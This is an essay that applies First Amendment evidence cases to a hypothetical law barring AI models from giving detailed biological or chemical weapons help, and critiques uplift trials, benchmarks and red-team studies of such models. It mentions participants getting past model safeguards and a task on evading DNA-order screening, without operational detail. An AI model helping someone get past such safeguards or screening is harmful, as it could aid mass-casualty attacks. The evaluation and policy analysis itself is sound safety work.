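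His objections were more specific than Scalia's. He saw no evidence that the games in the studies resembled the ones in Indianapolis arcades. The researchers had not found that a game ever caused anyone to commit a violent act, or that games had raised the level of violence anywhere. They also had not shown that the games' interactivity, rather than their violent images, caused the aggressive feelings. He concluded that the studies were not evidence that games were worse than violent films.

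Posner also noted that children in Indianapolis already saw a great deal of violence on television and in films, and that the city did not claim arcade games significantly increased whatever danger this posed. In AI policy terms, Indianapolis had offered no evidence of marginal risk, which is the kind of evidence a good uplift study would give a state.

The law professor Geoffrey Stone (2007), in *Sex, Violence, and the First Amendment*, called Posner's opinion the definitive one on censoring violent games. Posner thought common sense weighed against the city's ordinance, but he accepted that social science could overcome it. He said it was conceivable, though unlikely, that the city could prove its case at a full trial.

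### When professional bodies agree but the trials are missing

Governments often support a restriction with statements from expert organizations. Judge Britt Grant (2020) gave such statements very little weight in *Otto v. City of Boca Raton*. The city and the surrounding county had banned therapists from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, even through talk alone. Local officials said the therapy increased the risk of depression and suicide. Grant, writing for two of the three judges on an Eleventh Circuit panel, concluded that their documents contained "assertions rather than evidence", at least about speech-only therapy.

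Grant focused on a 2009 report by a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA), which had reviewed the published research. The task force had found a "complete lack" of rigorous recent prospective research, which follows people from the start of a treatment instead of questioning them afterward. Some former patients believed the therapy had harmed them and others believed it had helped, but the task force could not say how common harm was. Grant wrote that such equivocal conclusions could not satisfy strict scrutiny, even if she accepted every word of the report.

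The trial judge had thought it futile to demand more specific evidence when so many professional organizations opposed the therapy. Grant answered that this reasoning would let majority preference justify silencing speech. She pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association did not completely remove homosexuality from its manual of mental disorders until 1987. If professional consensus were enough, a city could once have used it to ban counseling that affirmed gay patients.

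Judge Beverly Martin, dissenting, reached the opposite conclusion from the same report. She stressed that the task force had found some evidence of harm, including depression and suicidal thoughts, and that many other health organizations agreed. She argued that no ethics board would approve the research the majority wanted, since it would require giving children a treatment that might lead them to suicide. Children could therefore continue to receive the therapy because it was too dangerous to study. The Eleventh Circuit (2022) declined to rehear the case with all of its judges.

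A state defending the example statute would have a milder form of Martin's problem. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, but they can ethically give half of them an AI model and test everyone on a harmless task. The state would therefore have less excuse than Boca Raton for coming to court without a controlled trial. A letter from AI executives or a statement by a panel of eminent biologists would probably not make up for the lack of one.

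In *Otto*, Grant thought the ordinances favored one viewpoint about sexuality and gender over another, and she warned in a footnote that one more good study might not have been enough to uphold them. A state could more easily defend a ban on detailed weapons instructions on this point, because the ban takes no side in a debate of that kind. A judge would have less reason to suspect that the state had invented the harm as a pretext.

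### Evidence of harm in *Chiles v. Salazar*

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that banned the same kind of therapy for minors. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law, and the justices ruled for her, eight to one, in March 2026.

The holding in *Chiles* concerned the level of scrutiny, though people on both sides will probably cite it as a decision about evidence. The lower courts had treated the therapy as professional conduct and asked only whether the law had a rational basis. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Colorado was regulating speech because of its viewpoint, so the courts should have applied a much stricter test. He mentioned the state's claim of "mounting evidence" that conversion therapy is "associated with" depression, anxiety and suicide attempts, but only to describe why the state said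 it had acted. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Colorado could meet the stricter test.

SCOTUSblog reported that the Court had strongly hinted that the ban would fail, but a contributor to the American Constitution Society (2026) thought Colorado was well placed to win because it had robust medical evidence that the therapy does not work and causes psychological harm. That seems optimistic, because "associated with" describes a correlation and Chiles's lawyers can quote what Grant said about the APA report.

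Critics have complained that the majority paid little attention to the research. Gay City News, in *SCOTUS rules Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors probably violates First Amendment*, described Gorsuch's opinion as "bereft" of the evidence that legislators had seen. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's commentary *Chiles v. Salazar* compares the case with *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the justices let Tennessee ban certain medical treatments for transgender minors despite the mainstream medical view that the treatments were safe and effective. The commentary argues that the Court accepts or rejects medical consensus depending on the result it prefers.

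This criticism is partly fair, but the difference has a legal explanation: Tennessee had regulated medical treatment, while Colorado had regulated speech. Tennessee therefore needed only a rational basis, and a state can meet that test even when most experts disagree with it. The justices did not rule on Colorado's evidence, so they did not find it insufficient.

Another passage in the Court's official summary of *Chiles* contrasts Colorado's ban with malpractice suits, in which a patient must provide "exacting proof of injury", a requirement that leaves more room for protected speech. Developers will cite this to argue that a state should let victims sue instead of banning speech in advance. The state can answer that damages are a poor remedy for an epidemic.

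The other passage is more useful to the state. Colorado lost one of its arguments because Chiles's speech had no close causal connection to any separate unlawful act. Making a biological weapon is a serious crime, so the state could argue that detailed instructions do have such a connection and offer an uplift study as support. The developer would reply that nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about pathogens commits no crime.

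### Research on social media and mental health

More recently, judges have assessed studies offered to defend laws that limit children's use of social media. In *NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024), an association of internet companies challenged a Utah law that made platforms check users' ages and switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for minors. Utah said social media was harming young people's mental health. Chief Judge Robert Shelby, of the federal trial court in Utah, applied strict scrutiny. Relying on *Brown*, he found that the state had not shown a clear causal relationship between minors' use of social media and poor mental health, and blocked the law before it took effect.

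Much of this research is hard to interpret because teenagers decide for themselves how much time to spend online. If the heaviest users are also the most depressed, social media may have made them depressed, or they may have turned to it because they already were.

In November 2025, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, which also decided *Otto*, let Florida enforce its limits on children's social media accounts while an appeal continued. The majority thought the law probably did not depend on the content of speech, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. A state whose research is mostly correlational would therefore do well to put much of its effort into arguing for intermediate scrutiny. The example statute is very unlikely to qualify because it depends on content.

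### The faults judges look for

Taken together, these rulings suggest that a judge applying strict scrutiny will look for the following faults in a study, or in the way a government uses it:

1. The study shows a correlation but not a cause, often because participants chose for themselves whether to play the game or use the product.
2. The researchers have admitted weaknesses in their methods, in print or under oath.
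3. The study measures something remote from the harm, such as a blast of noise instead of a violent act.
4. The effect is small or brief.
5. Other things that the law leaves alone have the same effect.
6. The researchers studied something different from what the law restricts. The games in Anderson and Dill's studies may not have resembled the ones in Indianapolis arcades, and much of the research in *Otto* covered more than talk therapy.
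7. Nobody can say how common the harm is.
8. Other studies, or other qualified experts, point the other way.
9. The government relies on the opinions of professional bodies because it lacks data.

Judges do not need to find all of these problems to strike down a law. In *Brown*, the majority treated California's failure to restrict other media with similar effects as enough by itself.

### How a randomized uplift trial would fare

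A randomized trial largely avoids the objection that a study shows only correlation, so a state relying on one is in a much better position than Utah was with its social media research. The trial also produces data, so the state does not have to rely on expert opinion alone.

An internet-only control arm helps answer the objection about other sources, which Anderson's testimony made so damaging for California, but it does not compare the restricted models with the AI tools the law exempts.

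The trial's design determines whether it studied the right thing. The example statute covers every general-purpose model available to the public, but a trial usually tests one or a few, and developers may have replaced them by the time of the hearing. Researchers may also have tested a version with its safeguards switched off. That could be appropriate for a law about what models are capable of saying, but a developer will point out that the public never had access to that version.

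The remaining faults are harder to avoid. A trial with volunteers does not show how many people want to make a weapon, or how often such people would turn to a chatbot. Good researchers will also describe the limits of their work, as the APA task force did, and opposing lawyers will quote those descriptions. A state should explain how much each weakness matters and whether it makes the measured uplift too high or too low. It should not choose less candid researchers, since cross-examination would probably expose the same weaknesses more embarrassingly.

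The gap between the task and the harm is probably the most serious of these difficulties. A developer would say, somewhat unfairly, that success on a safe laboratory exercise is this field's version of the noise blast. A laboratory exercise can test a skill that the dangerous work requires. Someone who cannot keep cells alive will struggle with any work that depends on live cells, whatever their intentions. The noise blast, by contrast, stands in for a general tendency toward violence, and psychologists disagree about how well it predicts violence outside the laboratory.

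But the comparison still has some merit. Posner complained that no study had found that a game caused a violent act, and no uplift trial could show that a model caused an attack. The closer a trial's tasks are to the skills whose absence would stop an attacker, the easier it is for the state to argue that the trial provides more than Scalia's "beginning". Written plans and quiz answers are weaker evidence of those skills than laboratory work.

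In *Brown*, Scalia dismissed the effects partly because they were too small to matter much even if they were real. The state must therefore also explain why a few extra successes on a step toward a weapon would matter.

Conflicting studies also weaken the state's case, as they did in *Brown*, but uplift studies with different results do not always conflict. A trial that finds no effect with an old model does not contradict one that finds an effect with a newer, more capable model, and a null result among experts does not contradict a positive result among beginners. Alito urged the Court to be cautious about a "new and rapidly evolving technology", and Scalia replied that the studies in the case had examined that technology and still fell short. Alito's point would not help a state much unless the state had tested recent models. If two good trials of similar models and similar people disagreed,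 the state would have serious difficulty proving causation.

### Did *Brown* ask too much of social science?

Critics of *Brown* argue that it requires more certainty than research on human behavior can usually provide. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to ten years of violent games, so they combine short experiments, long-term surveys and theory. A court that considers each kind of study separately can reject the experiments because they measure trivial things and the surveys because they show only correlation. This is the most persuasive part of the criticism, because each kind of study can make up for some of the other's weaknesses, and Scalia's opinion gives little sign that he considered them together.

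Critics have also objected to how judges treat experts. In *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?* (2011), the law professor Deana Pollard Sacks and the psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson compared the scientists who signed opposing briefs in *Brown* and found that those supporting California had published far more research on violence and aggression. Anderson was hardly neutral, but it is reasonable to ask how much relevant research each side's experts have done. If any disagreement among people with doctorates counts as uncertainty, an industry can create uncertainty by finding a few dissenters.

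Defenders of the demanding standard can point to the APA's later change of position on violent games. Breyer had relied partly on a 2005 APA resolution that linked the games to aggression. In 2020 the APA revised its position, warning that there was not enough evidence to connect the games with violent behavior, though it still saw a small, reliable association with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing. The revised position is closer to Scalia's description of the evidence than to Breyer's.

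The history of comic books also supports close scrutiny of such studies. Scalia recalled that the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate committee in 1954 that no home was secure while the crime comic industry existed. Wertham also helped persuade New York's legislature to pass a bill banning the sale of certain comics to minors, but the governor vetoed it. Decades later, the researcher Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers and reported that he had altered and exaggerated some of his evidence. A legislature that simply trusted the leading expert of the day would have restricted speech because of unreliable research.

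A demanding standard of proof does more damage when the feared harm is catastrophic and the decisive experiment is impossible, so Alito's and Martin's warnings deserve more attention in a biosecurity case than they received in their own cases. Even so, those warnings justify excusing the state only from producing evidence that nobody could obtain. Researchers can compare help from models with help from the internet, test recent versions, recruit enough people and choose realistic but harmless tasks. A state that lost without having done any of this could not fairly blame *Brown*.

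## Matching a study's design to the causal claim in the case

In the Indianapolis arcade case, Judge Posner rejected the experiments partly because nobody had shown that the games tested resembled those in the city's arcades. Uplift studies can fail for the same reason. If researchers test the wrong people, the wrong version of a model or the wrong step toward a weapon, even a flawless trial gives the judge evidence only about something the example statute does not regulate.

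### From a model's answer to an injury

In the state's theory of harm, someone who wants to hurt people gets information from a model, writes a plan, acquires materials, does the laboratory work, and then produces and releases an agent that injures people. An attacker who fails at any step hurts nobody, and no study can observe every step.

Researchers use four main kinds of study. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that the model answers on its own. In an uncontrolled red-team exercise, people play the attacker with a model's help, and experts review what they produce. A controlled planning study compares plans written by people with and without access to a model. A wet-lab trial compares how well two such groups perform harmless laboratory tasks.

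| Link in the chain | Benchmark | Uncontrolled red-team exercise | Controlled planning study | Wet-lab trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information obtained | What the model knows, with no human user | What people can get from the model, with no comparison | Indirectly, through the plans | Indirectly, through the lab work |
| Plan written | No | Yes, with no comparison | Yes, compared with a control arm | Only the plan for the lab tasks |
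| Materials acquired | No | On paper | On paper | Usually not |
| Laboratory work done | Questions about it | On paper | On paper | Yes, on harmless tasks |
| Agent produced | No | Experts' opinion | Experts' estimate | A harmless stand-in at most |
| Agent released | No | On paper | On paper | No |
| People hurt | No | Experts' opinion | Experts' estimate | No |

Planning studies cover the most links, but only on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants wrote plans that ran from acquiring resources to releasing the agent. Nobody carried the plans out, so experts estimated how likely each one was to succeed.

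A wet-lab trial gives much stronger evidence, but about fewer links in the causal chain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices as they attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials, so the trial could not show whether a model helps anyone obtain either. The tasks were also separate, and participants never had to combine them into one project.

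Lawyers on both sides will be tempted to apply a result about one link in the causal chain to the whole chain. A researcher quoted in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND working paper on randomized controlled trials (RCTs), warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the pathways nobody studied. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They conclude that no single study can settle whether a system is safe and that policy should rest on several studies with complementary designs. A state could follow that advice by pairing a planning study with a wet-lab trial.

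### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. By 2025 a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in the experts' own specialties. A state's lawyer might offer this result as proof that models help people make weapons.

A model's score on a virology test doesn't prove that the model helps people do better, because it describes the model working alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the test to people with and without models. On a scale from 0 to 1, novices averaged 0.051 with only the internet and 0.277 with models, an uplift of about 0.23. Experts without models averaged 0.222, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the claim that novices with models outperformed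 experts needs some caution.

Nobody could have calculated that uplift from the models' own scores. On a molecular biology test in the same study, the best model working alone scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253, about half as much. On a general test of difficult questions, novices using models scored higher than the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate or understate what people will achieve with it.

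Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason for the losses is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The team chose the models for their laboratory trial partly because of high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but novices who had those models were not significantly more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks.

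A comparison between a model and human experts has the same defect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. On 108 questions about correcting laboratory protocols, every model scored below the expert median of 42%. A lawyer could make the same models look better or worse than scientists by choosing the test, and neither result would measure what a person gains by using one.

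Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out danger. If a model fails easy questions about laboratory work, it probably can't teach the subject. Developers relied on this reasoning for years. But a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, points out that models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks. The researcher, who helped run the trial that Hong and colleagues describe, concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk.

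### What the control arm may use

An internet-only control arm shows what AI models add to the sources that the example statute exempts. It also stays fairly constant, which makes it easier to compare studies from different years.

However, few people still use an internet without AI. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI search summaries on participants' devices and on the network. They also stopped participants from emailing anyone or posting questions on forums. A real attacker might ask a person for help, and if human advice can partly replace a model's, the trial overstated the uplift.

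Cheating has the opposite effect, because control participants who secretly use a chatbot narrow the gap between the groups. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients probably couldn't get the drug. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted they had occasionally used AI tools, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

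Alternatively, a study can give the control arm the AI models that people already have. This measures marginal risk and is the right baseline for a law that covers only new models. It also matters to the example statute, because a trial whose control arm has only the internet would not measure how much of the uplift people could still get from open-weight models they have already downloaded.

An existing-model baseline can also hide a danger that builds gradually. Suppose each new model adds two percentage points to novices' success rate compared with the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the rate has risen by 20 points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A state should therefore measure uplift against both baselines and explain which causal claim each supports.

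Lawyers also need to check what a developer means by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND has used the word for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. An OpenAI document reporting "little uplift" in that sense would not be evidence about human performance.

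### Who takes part

Most studies recruit novices. There are far more novices than trained biologists, and laws like the example statute stem largely from the fear that a model could give an untrained person a specialist's abilities. Trained biologists need less help, but they can spot a bad answer, and they start much closer to success.

"Novice" covers a wide range of people. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and about half of their participants were studying biological sciences. For the biological part of the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in the subject but excluded anyone with a degree in it. A result from either group is weak evidence about a person who has never studied biology or about a disaffected postdoctoral researcher.

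The choice of participants also affects narrow tailoring. If a state proves uplift only among novices, the developer has a stronger case for the narrower law that would let verified researchers receive full answers. The state could resist that proposal more easily if a trial with trained biologists showed that they also gained a great deal, since verification would then give the most capable people the most help. The METR researcher expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

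Studies have to use volunteers because real attackers are not available. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a profile of a fictional attacker, including his life history, his motives and, in the biological scenario, a budget of $7,500. The profile probably makes the plans more realistic, but it can't reproduce an attacker's persistence or fear of arrest. It isn't obvious whether this makes volunteers perform better or worse than attackers would, and a lawyer who claims either should have to explain why.

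Skill with AI matters as well. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models before assigning them to groups, but 40% of those in the model arm never uploaded an image, even though doing so might have helped them diagnose a failed experiment. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used such a tool would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. The state may therefore argue that a trial understates what practiced users could do. This argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, which gets much less deference under *Brown* than a measurement does.

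### Safeguards on or off

Researchers who test a model with the developer's safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, switched on learn what the public product contributes. Testing with the safeguards off shows what the underlying model could contribute if someone got around them or the developer had never added them.

A trial run without safeguards provides little evidence about a safeguarded product. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release and found what they called material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. Quoting the first result as a description of the released product would mislead the court. The radiological finding also wouldn't support the example statute, which covers only biological and chemical agents.

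Safeguards do not always make much difference. Zhang and colleagues left them on, and 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. A developer could reply that benchmark questions look like ordinary science, so the models were less likely to refuse them than a request for help with a weapon.

Defending the example statute requires both kinds of evidence. The statute forbids the release of models that give detailed help, so a model that reliably refuses already complies. A trial of a model without safeguards tests whether the forbidden answers would be useful, but it takes a trial with safeguards to test whether the public can get them. The best design would have three arms: the internet alone, the internet plus a safeguarded model, and the internet plus the same model without safeguards. The difference in results between the two model arms would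 be the closest available estimate of what the statute could prevent.

Testing models on harmless tasks creates a less obvious mismatch, which may be the most awkward for the state. The models in the laboratory trial helped people grow ordinary cells and produce a harmless virus. The example statute would not forbid that help, because neither is on the official list of agents. If a model improves novices' performance mainly by teaching general laboratory skills, it could keep teaching those skills after the law took effect, and the state would fail to prove the second causal link.

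Researchers could test this directly by treating the harmless virus as though it were on the official list and configuring one version of the model to refuse detailed help with it, while still answering general questions about laboratory work. If novices using that version did just as well as novices using the full version, the statute would probably accomplish little. If they did much worse, the state would have unusually good evidence that restricting detailed answers matters.

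### Which models, how many people and how long

A trial of a single model suits a dispute over one company's product better than a challenge to the example statute. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as an attacker could. This design is more realistic than a single-model trial, but it cannot show how much any one company's model contributed, so a developer could accept the overall result and still deny that its own product made a difference.

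Models also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to two new models in its final weeks, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of tools. Silent updates are worse because researchers may not know about them. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that their team could no longer get the earlier version. If the two groups are exposed to such changes differently, the comparison becomes unreliable. Developers could largely solve the problem by promising to keep a fixed version available for the whole study.

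The evidence should match the kind of attacker the state describes, whether a lone individual or an organized group. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, and the Amazon study's biological scenario also featured a lone attacker. Individual work is easier to measure, and it fits the fear that a model could substitute for the colleagues an isolated person lacks. A model might help a team less, because the team can divide the work and may already include a specialist, or it might help more, because a specialist can make better use of its answers. A trial of individuals can't show which is true.

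The time allowed can change the result even if the model and the people stay the same. Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the laboratory trial offered 39 sessions of four hours each. In the laboratory trial, the model arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, so an earlier cutoff could have made a gain in speed look like a gain in ability. The state should say which of the two it is alleging. An attacker with no deadline may not care about six days, though faster work gives the police less time to intervene.

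### An outcome chosen in advance

Researchers who measure many things will usually find a difference somewhere. They can register their main outcome publicly before the study begins, so that nobody can pick out a favorable result afterward and present it as the one they were looking for. Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core laboratory tasks as their main outcome. They later lowered the threshold for success in producing the harmless virus, but before they knew which participants had used models. A cross-examiner would certainly ask whether they made this change to get a favorable result, and the timing is good evidence that they did not.

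Gupta and colleagues set a stricter rule, counting uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that participants revised with the model's help. This rule reduces false positives, but it can also hide a real effect on just one kind of plan. A judge should therefore look at the results for each kind of plan as well as the study's overall conclusion.

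A state that must prove causation needs a study whose main outcome could have gone against its claim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) argues that uplift is too poorly defined to measure without an explicit account of the feared attacker and that person's resources. It favors studying how AI changes what people do over testing whether uplift occurred. In its small pilot study, for example, false statements by the AI about laboratory equipment confused the volunteers. Such detail would help a court understand the main result but could not replace it.

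### Reading the report and keeping the evidence current

A lawyer can check these choices only if the researchers disclose them. An interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Developers sometimes withhold details for security or commercial reasons, which may be sensible but makes the result harder to rely on.

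*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist of 28 reporting criteria. Among other things, a developer should describe the attacker it is worried about, the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. It should also state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. A lawyer preparing to question a developer's expert could use that paper as a template.

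But satisfying STREAM isn't grounds for telling a judge that a study is reliable. The standard covers how well a study is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a badly flawed test. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote it for benchmarks and included only preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

Even a well-reported trial goes out of date quickly. The METR researcher counted four new frontier models released while the laboratory trial was running. Developers often have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The researcher proposes large trials about twice a year, used to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every new model.

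Benchmark scores could help a state whose best trial tested an older model. If scores had reliably tracked the results of earlier trials, a higher score would be some evidence that a newer model provides more uplift. So far the connection looks weak, because the high scores of mid-2025 models did little to predict novices' success in the laboratory. The state would have to establish the connection with repeated trials before relying on it. Those trials would be expensive, given the laboratory trial's reported cost of $1.9 million, but well within a state's means.

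## Studies that score answers and attack plans

Most published uplift studies are done on paper because that costs much less than a laboratory trial. Participants either answer biology questions with known answers or write attack plans, which experts grade. Since nobody carries out the plans, each grade is an expert's forecast of what would happen if someone did.

A well-run trial can show that a model caused higher grades. Higher grades indicate a better chance of success only if the graders' judgment is sound, and random assignment doesn't test their judgment. Lawyers should therefore examine the graders as closely as the experiment.

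### How experts grade a plan

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues describes its grading in more detail than most. Two technical experts and two experts on terrorist operations read each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The technical experts scored each step for accuracy and completeness and estimated the chance that it would work. The operational experts estimated the chance that security forces would stop the attacker. All four also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause mass casualties. When two graders disagreed widely, the researchers brought in another.

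Graders had to judge each step as though every earlier step had succeeded. The scores show which steps the model helped with, but a high score for a late step does not mean an attacker would get that far. The researchers also told graders not to penalize short answers, since participants had hours to write a plan and a real attacker might have months.

For biological plans written or revised with the model, the panel of technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the panel of operational experts put it at 19.6% for the same plans. The operational experts may have missed scientific mistakes, which would make the lower figure more reliable, and the researchers used it. Still, a judge could reasonably question whether either figure should be treated as a probability.

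Nobody can check these forecasts against outcomes, because no attack took place. A state could partly make up for this by asking the same experts to grade plans for harmless experiments and then paying a laboratory to run the experiments. If the highest-graded plans worked most often, an expert could at least testify that the grades have some predictive value.

Blinding can also be incomplete. Amazon's facilitators removed explicit references to large language models (LLMs), such as "the LLM told me," before the experts saw the plans, but writing style can also reveal a model's use. In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering study, responses written with a model were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. A grader who recognized that style and expected models to help might score the plan too generously.

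### Two early trials, and how later papers describe them

In 2024, the research organization RAND published one of the first controlled studies. Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had small teams plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet plus a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, there were 15 teams of several types, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and the plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability (p = 0.64). That p-value means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time if the models made no difference.

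A developer's expert could truthfully testify that RAND detected no effect, but not that there was none. The state's lawyer would ask how large an effect a study of 15 teams could have missed, and how many of the models on sale today existed in the summer of 2023.

OpenAI published a trial in early 2024 in which 50 biology experts and 50 students had either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. These differences were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for measuring many outcomes, though critics dispute its choice of statistical test.

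An expert witness for either side could describe those gains as small and uncertain. The state might point out that the experts gained more than the students, which would weaken the case for exempting verified scientists from the example statute. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the developer's lawyer could probably establish that with one question.

Neither trial gives a state much useful evidence, and for a while other studies didn't either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that previous uplift studies had found no effects or small ones that were generally not statistically significant. Developers will quote this finding, and the state should answer that it comes mostly from studies of older models.

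Lawyers should also be careful about relying on summaries. In their review of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's evaluations lacked control groups and randomization, but an appendix to the same paper lists the GPT-4 trial as a randomized controlled trial with 100 participants. The paper also says in one place that RAND tested GPT-4 and in another that RAND's models were anonymized. Such slips are ordinary in a long paper, but an expert who repeated one under oath could be challenged on it, so she should read the original studies.

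### What "4.16 times more accurate" compares

By 2026, researchers were finding clear effects, at least on questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. The state's lawyers will want to cite that figure prominently, but it is easy to misread.

The 4.16 figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, because the paper labels its 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 an odds-ratio interval. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, novices were right about 5% of the time without models and a little over 17% of the time with them. Their odds therefore rose roughly fourfold, from about 0.05 (5/95) to about 0.20 (17/83). Accuracy itself rose only about 3.4-fold, whereas a 4.16-fold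 rise would have brought it to nearly 21%.

The absolute gain of about 12 percentage points is a real improvement, and even the lower end of the interval implies a rise from 5% to about 12%. However, novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the "4.16 times more accurate" wording without saying that the figure refers to odds, so a witness who had read only the review could misstate the result on the stand.

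The study is also smaller than its eight sets of tasks suggest. Only 10 of its 57 participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. The researchers alternated each of these 10 between having models and not having them from one task to the next, which controls well for differences in ability but is not random assignment. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did the long coding and design exercises, usually one each. The researchers did assign this group at random.

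The gains varied widely by task. The average score rose from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about handling human pathogens, and from 0.167 to 0.778 on one DNA design exercise. Both groups scored zero on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders. That result would help a developer argue that mandatory screening is a workable alternative to restricting speech.

That argument may not last. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, reports that models working alone averaged up to 46.2% on a similar screening task that gave partial credit. However, the models faced only the test's screening tools, and nobody ordered any DNA.

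The most awkward result for the state came from a long virology design exercise, in which the internet-only group scored slightly higher than the group with models (0.582 to 0.534), though the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models made no difference because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, a model's main contribution to this kind of task may be finding the right paper, and the example statute does not restrict scientific papers. The state could reply that a novice may never find that paper or recognize its importance.

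The study reports that 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Language models coded the participants' comments, so the figure mostly measures how many people did not complain. The percentages in that part of the paper also match a group of 77, which is larger than the whole sample of 57, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

On this evidence, an expert for the state could testify that access to mid-2025 models caused novices to answer difficult biology questions correctly more often. On cross-examination, she would have to agree that ten people had answered most of the questions, and that participants who were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time, even with a model. The developer's lawyer would then ask how an amateur with such misplaced certainty would fare in a laboratory. The researchers call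 the link between digital tasks and laboratory work an urgent open question.

### Where Amazon set the pass mark

The Amazon study is the largest of the planning trials, and its results are mostly favorable to developers. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons topics. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Another group wrote a plan without the model, and a third used the model from the start. The first session lasted six hours and the second four.

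Biology, which had 139 participants, caused the least concern of the four subjects. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science, but revised plans did better on operational measures and came close to the threshold for material uplift. Only the radiological result met that threshold, so biology and chemistry, the two subjects in the example statute, both fell short.

Whether a result "fell short" depends on the pass mark, however, and the state should focus most of its cross-examination on it. The researchers required an improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range, or 10 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. The technical experts gave biological plans written or revised with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the plans written without the model had scored zero, the improvement would have been only 7 points, too small to pass.

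A company may sensibly decide that a 7% chance is too low to delay a product, but a legislature would take a different view of a rise from 1% to 7% in the chance of a biological attack succeeding. The study doesn't establish that any such rise occurred, and biological uplift didn't pass on other measures that would have sufficed, such as accuracy. Even so, an expert who told a judge that the study found "no uplift" in biology would be overstating its findings.

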